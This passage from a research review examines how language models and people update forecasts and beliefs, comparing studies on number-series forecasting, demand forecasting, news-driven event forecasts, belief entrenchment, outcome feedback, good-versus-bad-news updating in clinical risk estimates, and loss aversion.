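Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran a text version of the experiment on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from 2025. In each round, the prompt listed the 40 latest values, and the model forecast how much the series would change over the next two steps. The researchers set the model to give its most probable answer and collected 1,248 pairs of revisions and errors for each level of persistence.

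The slope was negative at every level. It was furthest from zero at a persistence of 0 and closest at 1, as it had been for people. The table also compares the spread of the model's one-step forecasts with the spread of the best forecasts, calculated from the AR(1) formula.

| Persistence | Slope b | Standard deviation of the series | Standard deviation of the best forecasts | Standard deviation of Qwen's forecasts |
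|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | −0.260 | no fixed value | no fixed value | 164.3 |

At persistences up to 0.8, Qwen's forecasts varied about as much as the series did, which was far too much. This hurt accuracy most at a persistence of 0, where Qwen's errors would have a standard deviation of about 27, compared with 20 for always forecasting 0.

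The cause is less certain. A model that repeated the latest value would produce equally variable forecasts, and its slope at a persistence of 0 would be −0.50, close to Qwen's. But at a persistence of 1, where repeating the latest value is the best strategy, its slope would be 0. Qwen's slope there is −0.260, which must have another source. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 15 in each forecast would produce a slope this large, and so would forecasting that about 40% of the latest change will happen again. Gao and colleagues report slopes but not perceived persistence, which would help to separate these explanations.

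The second experiment gives clearer evidence that the latest value had too much influence on forecasts. Qwen received 12 months of returns for an S&P 500 company, without the company's name or any dates, and forecast the next month's return. Across 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024, when the latest month's return was one percentage point higher, Qwen's forecast was 0.39 points higher, but the actual return the following month was 0.05 points lower. Telling the model to act as a rational investor did not help in either experiment, but additional training on better forecasts largely removed the overreaction.

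Neither experiment can show how Qwen responds to its own mistakes, because the prompts, as Gao and colleagues describe them, contained past values but not the model's past forecasts. The model had no record of its predictions, so a missed forecast could not have caused the overreaction.

### Six models with their earlier forecasts in view

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) kept the model's forecasts in the conversation. Their January 2026 draft covers twelve models, but only six, released in 2023 and 2024, accepted graphs and could do the forecasting task. Three are large (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and the researchers class the other three (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) as smaller.

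Each model began with a graph of 40 values and forecast the next two. It then received a graph with one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all. Every new prompt included the earlier graphs, questions and answers. The researchers generated 100 series for each of the six levels of persistence.

The large models' perceived persistence was close to the true value for forecasts one step ahead. The smaller models overstated persistence, most of all when it was low, as people do. Large and small models differed in the same way on psychology questions about beliefs.

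The large models did worse in two variations. In one, they forecast five steps ahead and also overstated persistence. The measure may exaggerate this problem because it takes the fifth root of the forecast's response to the latest value. With a true persistence of 0.2, that response should be 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. A forecast that moved by 5% of the latest value would count as a perceived persistence of 0.55.

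In the other variation, the researchers told the models that the series was a stationary AR(1) process with a persistence between 0 and 1. This accurate information made even the large models' one-step forecasts more biased, although it had made no difference to the MIT students.

The two experiments differed in more than whether the model saw a record of its past forecasts, so that record may not explain why GPT-4 forecast well and Qwen poorly. Bini and colleagues used graphs and asked for levels, while Gao and colleagues used lists of numbers and asked for changes. Qwen is also probably much smaller than GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. Bini and colleagues fitted one line to all five rounds together, so the results don't show whether the models learned from their errors as the rounds went on. Even in the last round, a model had seen the outcomes of only four of its one-step forecasts.

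### Stable and unstable demand

An older experiment measures the reaction to forecast errors more directly. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had people forecast demand for a product from its history. Two kinds of random shock affected demand. A temporary shock, with standard deviation n, changes demand in one period only, while a permanent shock, with standard deviation c, moves its underlying level for good. The best forecast corrects the previous one by a fraction of its error:

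F_{t+1} = F_t + α(D_t − F_t)

Here F_t is the forecast for period t, D_t is actual demand, and α is the learning rate. The best value of α depends on the ratio W = c²/n²:

α* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

In the stable series, c was 0 and n was 10. Every surprise is temporary, so the forecaster should ignore it, and α* approaches 0 as W does. In the unstable series, c was 40 and n was 10. W is then 16 and α* is 2/(1 + √1.25), or 0.94, so the forecaster should adjust the forecast by nearly all of each surprise. If the forecast was 500 and demand turned out to be 520, the next forecast should be 500 in the stable series and about 519 in the unstable one.

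People moved too far in the stable series and not far enough in the unstable one. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, confirmed the result with 135 students in Texas and 139 in Michigan. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had proposed that such errors occur because people respond mainly to the signal they receive and only secondarily to the kind of system that produced it.

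Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave the task to 11 language models without a special reasoning mode. Each model played the role of 67 managers for 50 rounds. The prompt listed demand for the latest 30 weeks, and the model's earlier answers stayed in its context. All 11 models overreacted in the stable series and underreacted in the unstable one. The table gives learning rates for six of the models and for the people in the original experiment and the replication.

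| Forecaster | Stable series (best rate 0) | Unstable series (best rate 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| People, original experiment | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| People, Texas | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| People, Michigan | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models reacted less than people, but they compare the models with human rates of 0.59 and 0.89, well above the rates Katok and colleagues give for both the original participants and their own participants. By those lower rates, Llama reacted about as strongly as the original participants, and Qwen reacted at least as strongly as people in the stable series.

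The agreement between models and people is also less significant than it seems, because a forecaster that used the same learning rate for every series would overreact in the stable series and underreact in the unstable one, as long as that rate was between 0 and 0.94. All six models in the table adapted somewhat, reacting more in the unstable series, but GPT-4o mini's learning rate rose only from 0.08 to 0.20 when it should have risen from 0 to 0.94.

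The benchmark of 0 is also a little too strict, because it is right only if the forecaster already knows the average level of demand. A model that is given only the latest 30 weeks of demand can sensibly forecast their average, which gives the newest week a weight of 1/30, or about 0.03. The 0.08 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini is not far above that.

These deviations increase forecast error by very different amounts. If each forecaster applied its learning rate from the table in every round, the original participants' typical error would be about 11% larger than necessary in the stable series and 3% larger in the unstable one. This fits the finding of Kremer and colleagues that people's biases reduce their accuracy more in stable conditions. GPT-4o mini's typical error, by contrast, would be only 2% larger than necessary in the stable series but 60% larger in the unstable one, where it would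 keep lagging behind real changes in demand.

### Reacting to a number or to a mistake

The learning rate in the demand experiment looks like a measure of how strongly a forecaster responds to being wrong. But the formula can also be written as

F_{t+1} = (1 − α)F_t + αD_t

If the rate is 0.4, the forecast was 500 and actual demand was 520, both versions give a next forecast of 508. The forecaster corrects a mistake in the first version and averages an old estimate with a new number in the second.

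The formula can fit a forecaster that keeps no record of its old estimates. For example, a spreadsheet could calculate a weighted average of past demand from scratch every week, giving each week 60% of the weight of the week after it. The formula would fit its forecasts perfectly with a learning rate of 0.4.

Katok and colleagues used a fuller regression that separates the forecast error from the latest change in demand. In their two samples, the weight on the latest change was close to zero in both series, so people were not just following the latest change, though the spreadsheet would also produce a weight near zero.

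To find out whether a model reacts to its own mistakes, researchers would have to change its recorded forecasts while keeping the actual numbers the same. Suppose demand was 520 last week. One copy of the model could be shown a past forecast of 500 for that week, another a forecast of 540, and a third no forecast. If all three made the same new forecast, the past forecasts had no effect.

An ideal forecaster would pass this test by ignoring the record, since the series itself contains everything relevant. But a flawed forecaster might have good reason to use the record. For example, Qwen could learn from a long list of exaggerated forecasts that it should make smaller changes.

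None of the three studies of models tested the same model both with and without its own forecasts included. Gao and colleagues left the forecasts out, while Bini and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept them in.

Each of the three studies also fits a single slope or learning rate to all errors, instead of estimating separate ones for positive and negative errors. If a model used a rate of 0.6 after demand was higher than expected and 0.2 after it was lower, the fitted rate would be around 0.4 and would not show the difference. Number forecasts would be a good place to look for such a difference because the benchmark is simple. In the demand task, the best learning rate is the same for all errors, whatever their sign or size.

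In number forecasts, the closest equivalent to a success is a small error, so a test for unequal learning from success and failure would compare the learning rate after small errors with the rate after large ones. Comparing positive with negative errors would not test this, because a forecast that is 20 too low is just as wrong as one that is 20 too high, and people in these experiments earned less for either.

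The average forecast offers a rough check for unequal reactions to high and low values. In a series with a persistence of 0 and shocks as large as those in Qwen's test, a forecaster with a rate of 0.6 for high values and 0.2 for low values would forecast about 10 too high on average. In the five series with a persistence below 1, where the long-run average was 0, Qwen's one-step forecasts averaged between −0.6 and 1.0, and its two-step forecasts averaged between 1.1 and 3.0. It is therefore unlikely that Qwen reacts much more strongly to high values than to low ones, at least when it forecasts the next value in a series.

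## Probabilities of real events, revised as news arrives

In the number series, a formula gave the correct update. No such formula exists for a question like whether the US Senate will abolish the filibuster by 2029, so researchers have to judge a model's revisions another way. One group compared them with the revisions of a human crowd. Another checked whether they could be predicted from the model's initial estimate. A few groups also showed models how their questions had turned out.

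### Small models and a human crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test based on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. It has 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question and a news item. Each question had at least 100 human forecasts.

To find relevant news, the researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one most similar to the comment. The models saw only the article's title and headline.

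The researchers tested three DeepSeek models trained to reason before answering, and the ordinary Qwen or Llama model corresponding to each. All six had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model made two forecasts per question, in separate prompts. The first prompt contained the question and its opening date, and the second added a news item and its date. The model rated the event's likelihood from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain).

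The main measure is *directional accuracy*. The researchers labelled each revision "up", "down" or "still", and counted how often the model's label matched the crowd's.

| Model | Ordinary version, latest news item | Reasoning version, latest news item | Reasoning version, all news so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
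| Llama, 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

These scores are very low, since labels picked at random would match a third of the time. Part of the reason is that the models' answers were rounded, while the researchers counted any movement in stated probabilities as a change. If the crowd went from 62% to 64%, its label was "up", but a model that agreed perfectly would have answered 6 both times and been marked wrong. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the scores were between 0.21 and 0.34 even when the researchers read the models' confidence from token probabilities and ignored changes of less than five percentage points.

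Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revised too little. They suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short news item, but they did not test this explanation. Their main error score, the squared difference between the model's revision and the crowd's, doesn't show whether a model revised too little or too much. The better evidence for underreaction is that some models often did not revise at all. For example, when asked directly for the direction of change, the two larger reasoning models tended to answer "still", meaning no change.

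When the prompt listed every news item since the question opened, the two larger models matched the crowd less often and more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed. This is hard to explain by conservatism alone and suggests that the models also had trouble judging which items mattered.

The models did much better when they were asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored almost 0.49, compared with 0.34 when the researchers subtracted one stated probability from another. Subtraction combines the noise in two answers, which a direct question avoids. But the direct question doesn't measure the size of the change, so it can't detect overreaction or underreaction. Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

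### Is the crowd a good standard?

Yuan and colleagues had good reason to use the crowd's forecast, rather than the final outcome, as their benchmark. A forecast of 10% can be the best possible at the time and still look bad if the event happens. Metaculus forecasts have also generally been well calibrated.

But a calibrated crowd is not a Bayesian benchmark, because it may revise late if some forecasters have not yet returned to the question. Its revision also reflects everything that happened since the question opened, while the model usually received one headline, which may not have been what changed the crowd's forecast. A model that revised less than the crowd could therefore have been right to do so. Giving the models all the news narrows this gap in information, but they did no better in that condition, so the objection weakens the finding but does not refute it.

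The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities in a way that matters for anyone looking for an asymmetry. If P is the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, they used

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−log₂(2P)))

This leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 100% into 0.73. A rise in P from 60% to 80% counts as 10 percentage points, while a fall from 40% to 20% counts as 21. Even a model whose probabilities matched the crowd's exactly would seem to revise by the wrong amount, and the error would depend on whether the revision was up or down.

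The models are also small and date from 2024 and early 2025. Recent agents clearly use news. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. It used the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the results, with the actual outcome counted as 1 and all others as 0. Lower scores are better. When the agents could search the news, their average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Scores improved about ten times more from one forecast to the next when there was a lot of new evidence than when there was little (0.071 against 0.007).

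The market improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438, and the agents improved about 40% as much. Underreaction could explain this gap, but so could traders having information that was missing from the agents' news archive.

EvolveCast is also limited because models never saw their own earlier forecasts. It tests how models respond to news, but can't show whether they defend a prediction they have made. *Forecast-Dojo* comes closer, because agents in one condition had a notebook containing their previous assessment. The notebook improved the average scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. Scores improved over the life of an event by 0.059 with the notebook and 0.064 without it. If seeing their earlier assessments made these agents stubborn, the effect on accuracy was small.

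### Revisions that can be predicted in advance

A rational forecaster's expected update is zero, as explained earlier. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs neither a crowd nor an outcome. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value.) They fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

where b is the model's probability before it reasons further and Δb is the change afterwards. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to go up and low ones tend to go down, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

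Suppose a model starts at 20% on half of its questions and at 80% on the other half. After reasoning, the first group averages 17% and the second 83%. The average changes are −0.03 and +0.03, so the score is 0.06/0.60, or 0.10. A rational forecaster could make much larger revisions and still score 0, for example by moving from 80% to 90% half the time and to 70% the other half.

The Martingale Score misses some errors. A model that raised every probability by three points would score 0, because β₀ would absorb the change. A model that made exactly half of every correct update would also score 0, because correct updates average zero and halving them doesn't change that. The underreaction that Yuan and colleagues describe could therefore be severe in a model with a perfect score.

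He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions covered event forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers sometimes asked for critical thinking and sometimes told the model to favour its initial view. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each stage. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers.

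With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. Asking for critical thinking barely changed the overall average. With debate instead, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative and none was significantly different from zero.

A slope of 0.037 applies to a single step of reasoning, so its effect can accumulate over many steps. If a model started at 70% and moved away from 50% at this rate for ten steps, it would end at about 79% without any new information.

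Noise in the readings is unlikely to have produced these results, because it lowers the slope, as in the tests described earlier. A more serious problem is that people and models often begin an argument cautiously and conclude firmly, so a reader would see growing confidence even if the model's underlying forecast had not changed. A model that started out underconfident would also get a positive score for correcting itself.

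The link between entrenchment and accuracy is therefore important. Among the forecasting set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, those with a score near 0 did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those with a score of 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but they compared different set-ups and did not change entrenchment on its own, so weak reasoning could have caused both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts. They also acknowledge that they did not find the link for paper decisions.

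The result concerns a model elaborating on its own view without new outside evidence. It is still relevant to a model that keeps notes on its forecasts, because each new session starts from text in which the model has already taken a position.

### Forecasters that see how their questions resolved

When a question resolves, a forecaster can learn about the world, such as who won an election, and about its own forecasting. If the forecaster gave 80% to ten events and eight happened, it has no reason to change its confidence. If only five happened, it should become less confident on similar questions.

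Several systems now return resolved outcomes to the forecaster, some through training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live cycle of predictions, outcomes and training. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a system that writes questions each day from the news on 125 websites and learns from the answers a day later. The experiments below instead put the outcomes in the agent's context or memory, and none of them compares the effects of successful and failed predictions.

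*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In a replay of January to March 2026, agents built on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, made forecasts on 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles. On each simulated day, an agent could search the news published so far and revise any open forecast. After a question's date had passed, the answer appeared in the agent's file next to its last forecast.

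The questions had no list of options, so agents had to name possible answers and give each a probability. The score was 1 for full confidence in the right answer, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for full confidence in a wrong answer.

In one experiment, every agent started with the first forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. As questions resolved, the agents received feedback that these forecasts were earning negative scores. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, while Qwen hardly improved. None of the five agents reached a score of 0 by the end, although they could have done so by withdrawing the forecasts.

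Goel and colleagues conclude that agents do not adapt enough when they start from bad forecasts. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment does not isolate the response to failure. It had no matching group that was given the same forecasts but not shown the scores. The final score also includes questions that resolved early, before the agent had much feedback. Another model made the forecasts for four of the five agents, so the results cannot show whether an agent sticks with a prediction because it made that prediction itself.

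A second experiment compared GPT-5.5's final forecasts with new ones. After three months of revising, its most likely answer was correct on 24.8% of questions. When GPT-5.5 considered each question separately, one day before it resolved and with no earlier forecast, it was correct on 31.2%. Whatever the agent learned from its resolved questions did not make up for the disadvantages of the three-month run. Attachment to old forecasts may have been one disadvantage, and keeping track of hundreds of questions at once was surely another.

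Goel and colleagues tested three models without the ability to write notes, and all three did worse than they had with it. With notes, agents were often better at keeping a sensible forecast when a search found only weak evidence. But the researchers also saw agents treat their old explanations and lessons as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. The notes mixed outcomes with news and earlier reasoning, so the benefit can't be attributed to outcomes alone.

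Two other groups built memories specifically from resolved forecasts. *ForecastCompass* (2026) has an agent turn its reviews of resolved questions into general advice for each type of question, such as which evidence to check and how confident to be. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons from past forecasts and gives each one a weight. Both groups used Prophet Arena, a stream of forecasting questions about real events. The table gives average Brier scores.

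| System | Model | Without memory | With memory of resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ForecastCompass* | GPT-5-mini | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| *ForecastCompass* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.202 | 0.118 |
| *Live-Evo* | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| *Live-Evo* | GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| *Live-Evo* | GPT-5-mini | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| *Live-Evo* | Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.18 |

GPT-5-mini's error was halved in one system but barely changed in the other. The weeks and prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that the benefit of outcome feedback depends heavily on how the system uses it. Results from a simpler method in the *ForecastCompass* experiments also suggest this. The agent received its forecast and the outcome, wrote a reflection on what went right or wrong, and saw relevant reflections on later questions. This did not change GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena (0.150 with and without it).

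Continued feedback also mattered less than it appears from the table. GPT-5-mini already scored 0.083 with a version of the *ForecastCompass* memory that the agent never revised after the start, and weekly revisions improved that score by only 0.008. They helped Gemini somewhat more, improving its score from 0.134 to 0.118.

On a second set of questions, FutureX, the *ForecastCompass* memory again helped both models, improving GPT-5-mini's score from 0.241 to 0.187. *Live-Evo* had little effect on these questions, with changes in error across four models ranging from a 4.4% reduction to a 1.3% increase.

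*Live-Evo* treats good and bad results differently by design. The system forecasts each question with and without its stored lessons, then raises or lowers the lessons' weights by the difference in score, so gains and losses count equally. But new lessons come only from the worst 30% of forecasts, and the system keeps one only if it improves the forecast on a second attempt at the same question. An agent with this memory reads mostly about its failures. If it became too cautious, the selection of lessons could be the cause, even if the model itself gave hits and misses equal weight.

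*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that returns to open questions and uses what it has found since its last visit to revise its general forecasting advice. The agent gets feedback sooner than if it waited for the questions to resolve, but it has to judge for itself whether its earlier forecast was going wrong. If it tends to favour its own view, that bias could affect both the feedback and how the agent responds to it.

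## Good and bad news, gains and losses

Psychologists still disagree about whether people update their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news. Language models have no health or savings, but they learned from text by people who do, so they could have the same asymmetry. Few experiments have tested this directly. Many more have recorded how models bet or trade after gains and losses, which is weaker evidence about beliefs.

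### People learning their own risks

In the *belief-update task*, people estimate their risk of an event, learn how common it is, and estimate their risk again. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, analysed the answers of 27 people about 80 unpleasant events, such as cancer and car theft. Participants began by estimating the average person's risk of each event, and it was good news if the figure they later saw was lower than expected. The researchers had secretly invented the figures so that good and bad news were about equally surprising (13.5 and 13.9 percentage points from participants' guesses).

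Participants changed their estimates of their own risk by 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad news. Other experiments have found a larger gap. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports average updates of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news for unpleasant events. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, describe their experiment as the first independent replication of the difference in updating between healthy and depressed people. Healthy people updated more after good news, while people with depression did not.

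The main statistical objection is that unequal updates can be correct, as in the earlier examples. Suppose two people believe the average risk is 30%, but one puts her own risk at 20% and the other puts his at 40%. Under Bayes' rule, if they learn a new average, each person should keep the same ratio between their own odds and the average odds. The table shows how each should update if the average is 10 points lower or higher than they thought.

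| First estimate of own risk | If the average is 20% | If the average is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7% (down 7.3 points) | 28.0% (up 8.0 points) |
| 40% | 28.0% (down 12.0 points) | 50.9% (up 10.9 points) |

The first person would look slightly pessimistic and the second slightly optimistic, though neither is biased. Problems like this are partly why Shah and colleagues, in the simulations mentioned earlier, judged the method unsuitable.

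Kuzmanovic and Rigoux therefore compared each update with the Bayesian one, and people still fell further short of it after bad news. A rough check using their averages gives the same result. By the rule above, participants should have lowered their risk estimates by about 13 points after good news and raised them by about 14 after bad news. They made about 59% of the expected change after good news and 47% after bad news, so they underreacted to both.

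Another objection is that when every event is unpleasant, good news always means a lower estimate, and people might find it easier to revise downwards. Pleasant events separate the two explanations, because good news about them means a higher estimate. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, people still updated more after good news about pleasant events than after bad news, but the difference was small (8.7 points against 7.8). Hobbs and colleagues got inconclusive results for pleasant events.

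Burton and colleagues reported that people revise their beliefs more when a neutral event turns out to be less likely than expected than when it turns out to be more likely. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) repeated the test with 100 people and found no difference. They also argue that the earlier data do not support the claim, but this is less clear. In the pooled data, one of the four analyses they list found an asymmetry, and the other three narrowly missed statistical significance.

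Barron avoided most of these problems by telling participants everything a Bayesian needs to know. There were two possible states of the world. Participants knew the prior probability of each state, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and the probability *q* that a signal was correct. Some earned a larger bonus in one state than in the other, so a signal could be good or bad news for them. Barron then estimated how much weight they gave each kind of signal:

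- After good news, new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + γ₁ log(q/(1 − q))
- After bad news, new log-odds = δ × old log-odds − γ₂ log(q/(1 − q))

For a Bayesian, δ, γ₁ and γ₂ are all 1. If γ₁ were 2, one piece of good news would count as two. Barron found no evidence that γ₁ and γ₂ differed, and average updating was close to Bayesian. Individuals varied a great deal, but no sizeable group consistently favoured good or bad news. Of the other experiments Barron reviews, some found more weight on good news, some found more on bad news, and some found no difference. A financial stake alone therefore does not seem to produce the asymmetry reliably, even in people.

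### Worsening and improving patients

Nobody appears to have run the belief-update task on a language model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of optimism, in which models estimate how likely a good or bad situation is for themselves and for someone else. But the test gives the models no new information, so it cannot measure updating.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. Half of them later needed invasive ventilation, and the other half were matched to them by sex, age and type of unit. At up to four points during the first day, a language model estimated each patient's risk of needing invasive ventilation within 24 hours.

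To compare good and bad news, the researchers kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment fixed and invented the next measurements. In the worsening version, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplemental oxygen. The improving version reversed these changes. The researchers tested three sizes of change for 4,545 pairs of consecutive assessments, using only Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

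| Strength | Change in breaths per minute, oxygen saturation and oxygen flow | Rise in estimated risk after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference | Difference after correcting for room on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4, 2 points, 1 litre per minute | 16.43 points | 11.66 points | 4.78 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 8, 4 points, 2 litres per minute | 30.86 points | 18.72 points | 12.14 points | 0.061 |
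| Strong | 14, 7 points, 4 litres per minute | 45.21 points | 25.55 points | 19.65 points | 0.158 |

Added text alone rarely changed the estimates. When the researchers only repeated the old measurements, the model gave exactly the same number 97% of the time.

The correction in the last column is needed because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the distance from the earlier estimate to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%, then subtracted the second fraction from the first. After this correction, the asymmetry reversed slightly for subtle evidence but remained for moderate and strong evidence.

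This correction is not a Bayesian benchmark, because with equally strong evidence in either direction, a Bayesian would score 0 only when starting at 50%. Suppose the earlier estimate is 20% and the new evidence multiplies or divides the odds by four. A Bayesian would move up to 50% or down to 6%. The rise covers 0.38 of the distance to 100% and the fall covers 0.71 of the distance to 0%, so the corrected difference would be −0.33. Starting from 80%, it would be +0.33.

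The asymmetry depended heavily on the earlier estimate. With strong evidence, the corrected difference was 0.324 in the group with the lowest earlier estimates and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the other three. If good and bad measurements were equally informative, the error in the low-risk group would be even larger than it seems, because a Bayesian's score there would be negative. In the highest group, a small positive score could be correct.

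But the measurements probably weren't equally informative. Zeng and Zhang matched them by size, not by how much they should change the risk. An oxygen saturation of 96% can fall seven points to 89%, but it can't rise seven points because the maximum is 100%. A breathing rate of 20 breaths per minute would rise to 34 after strong worsening, but the matching improvement would lower it to 6, well below the range of 12 to 20 that the researchers treat as normal. They kept all values within physiological limits, which probably made many improvements smaller than the deteriorations they were paired with. This problem grows with the size of the change, and the asymmetry did too.

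The experiment also cannot show whether the model reacts more to bad news or revises upwards more easily, since worsening always meant a higher number. Researchers could separate the two by asking for the probability that the patient will *avoid* ventilation, much as psychologists addressed the same problem by adding pleasant events. The model would still react more to worsening if it were more sensitive to bad news, but would react more to improvement if it revised upwards more easily.

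Zeng and Zhang tested the asymmetry only on Qwen3-8B. They separately tested whether models forecast better when they can see their previous assessments, using eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average error increased in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous assessment raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. This could happen if the model raises its estimates more readily than it lowers them, but the researchers did not test that explanation. Even without its previous assessments, Qwen3-8B barely distinguished patients who would need a ventilator from those who would not. Its AUROC was 0.545 without them and 0.541 with them.

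### Caution about patients

Missing a patient who is getting worse is usually a more serious mistake than raising a false alarm. That is a reason for the doctor to act even when the risk is low, but the model should still report the risk accurately. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act whenever the risk is above 10%. If the model also errs on the side of caution and reports 10% when the true risk is 5%, the doctor will act at 5%, as if a missed case were 19 times as bad. The doctor didn't choose that trade-off and can't correct for it without knowing how much the model has exaggerated.

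An unequal response could still be correct for other reasons. Worsening measurements may be better evidence than improving ones, for example because a patient can improve briefly and then relapse. In addition, the model was predicting a decision by doctors. If caution makes doctors quick to ventilate patients who deteriorate, the true probability of ventilation is higher, and a good forecast should reflect that.

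Because the measurements were invented, there are no real outcomes to show whether Qwen3-8B's response was too strong. A better test would use real patients whose measurements worsened or improved by similar amounts and check the model's calibration in each group. If the model gave the worsening patients an average 60% chance of needing a ventilator and only 40% needed one, it would have overestimated their risk, and caution would not justify the error.

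### Loss aversion

*Loss aversion* means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size when making a choice. It is a preference, so someone can be loss-averse and still have accurate beliefs. For example, one gamble in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) is a coin toss in which the player wins $6 or loses $5. A person who refuses it may know that the chance of winning is 50%.

If *p* is the believed chance of winning and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains, a person refuses this gamble when

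6p < 5λ(1 − p)

A person who puts p at 50% refuses the bet if their λ is above 1.2. A person with no loss aversion (λ = 1) also refuses if they put p below about 45%. We therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether the person dislikes losses or underestimates the chance of winning. The same ambiguity arises when a language model bets less after a loss.

Bini and colleagues also gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions about preferences and beliefs. One pair of preference questions shows how the two differ. People who have just received $1,000 usually prefer another $500 for certain to a 50% chance of another $1,000. People who have just received $2,000 usually prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. The probabilities are stated, so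 a mistaken belief can't explain why people switch from the certain option to the gamble.

More advanced and larger models answered the preference questions more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. The trend was the opposite on the ten questions about beliefs, where more advanced and larger models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Some of these differences between models are only one question.

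Bini and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human and that more data and computing power improve its beliefs. Telling models to act as rational investors had only a modest effect. These models are old, but the result is a good reason not to infer that a model's beliefs are biased just because it bets like a human.

### Bets after wins and losses

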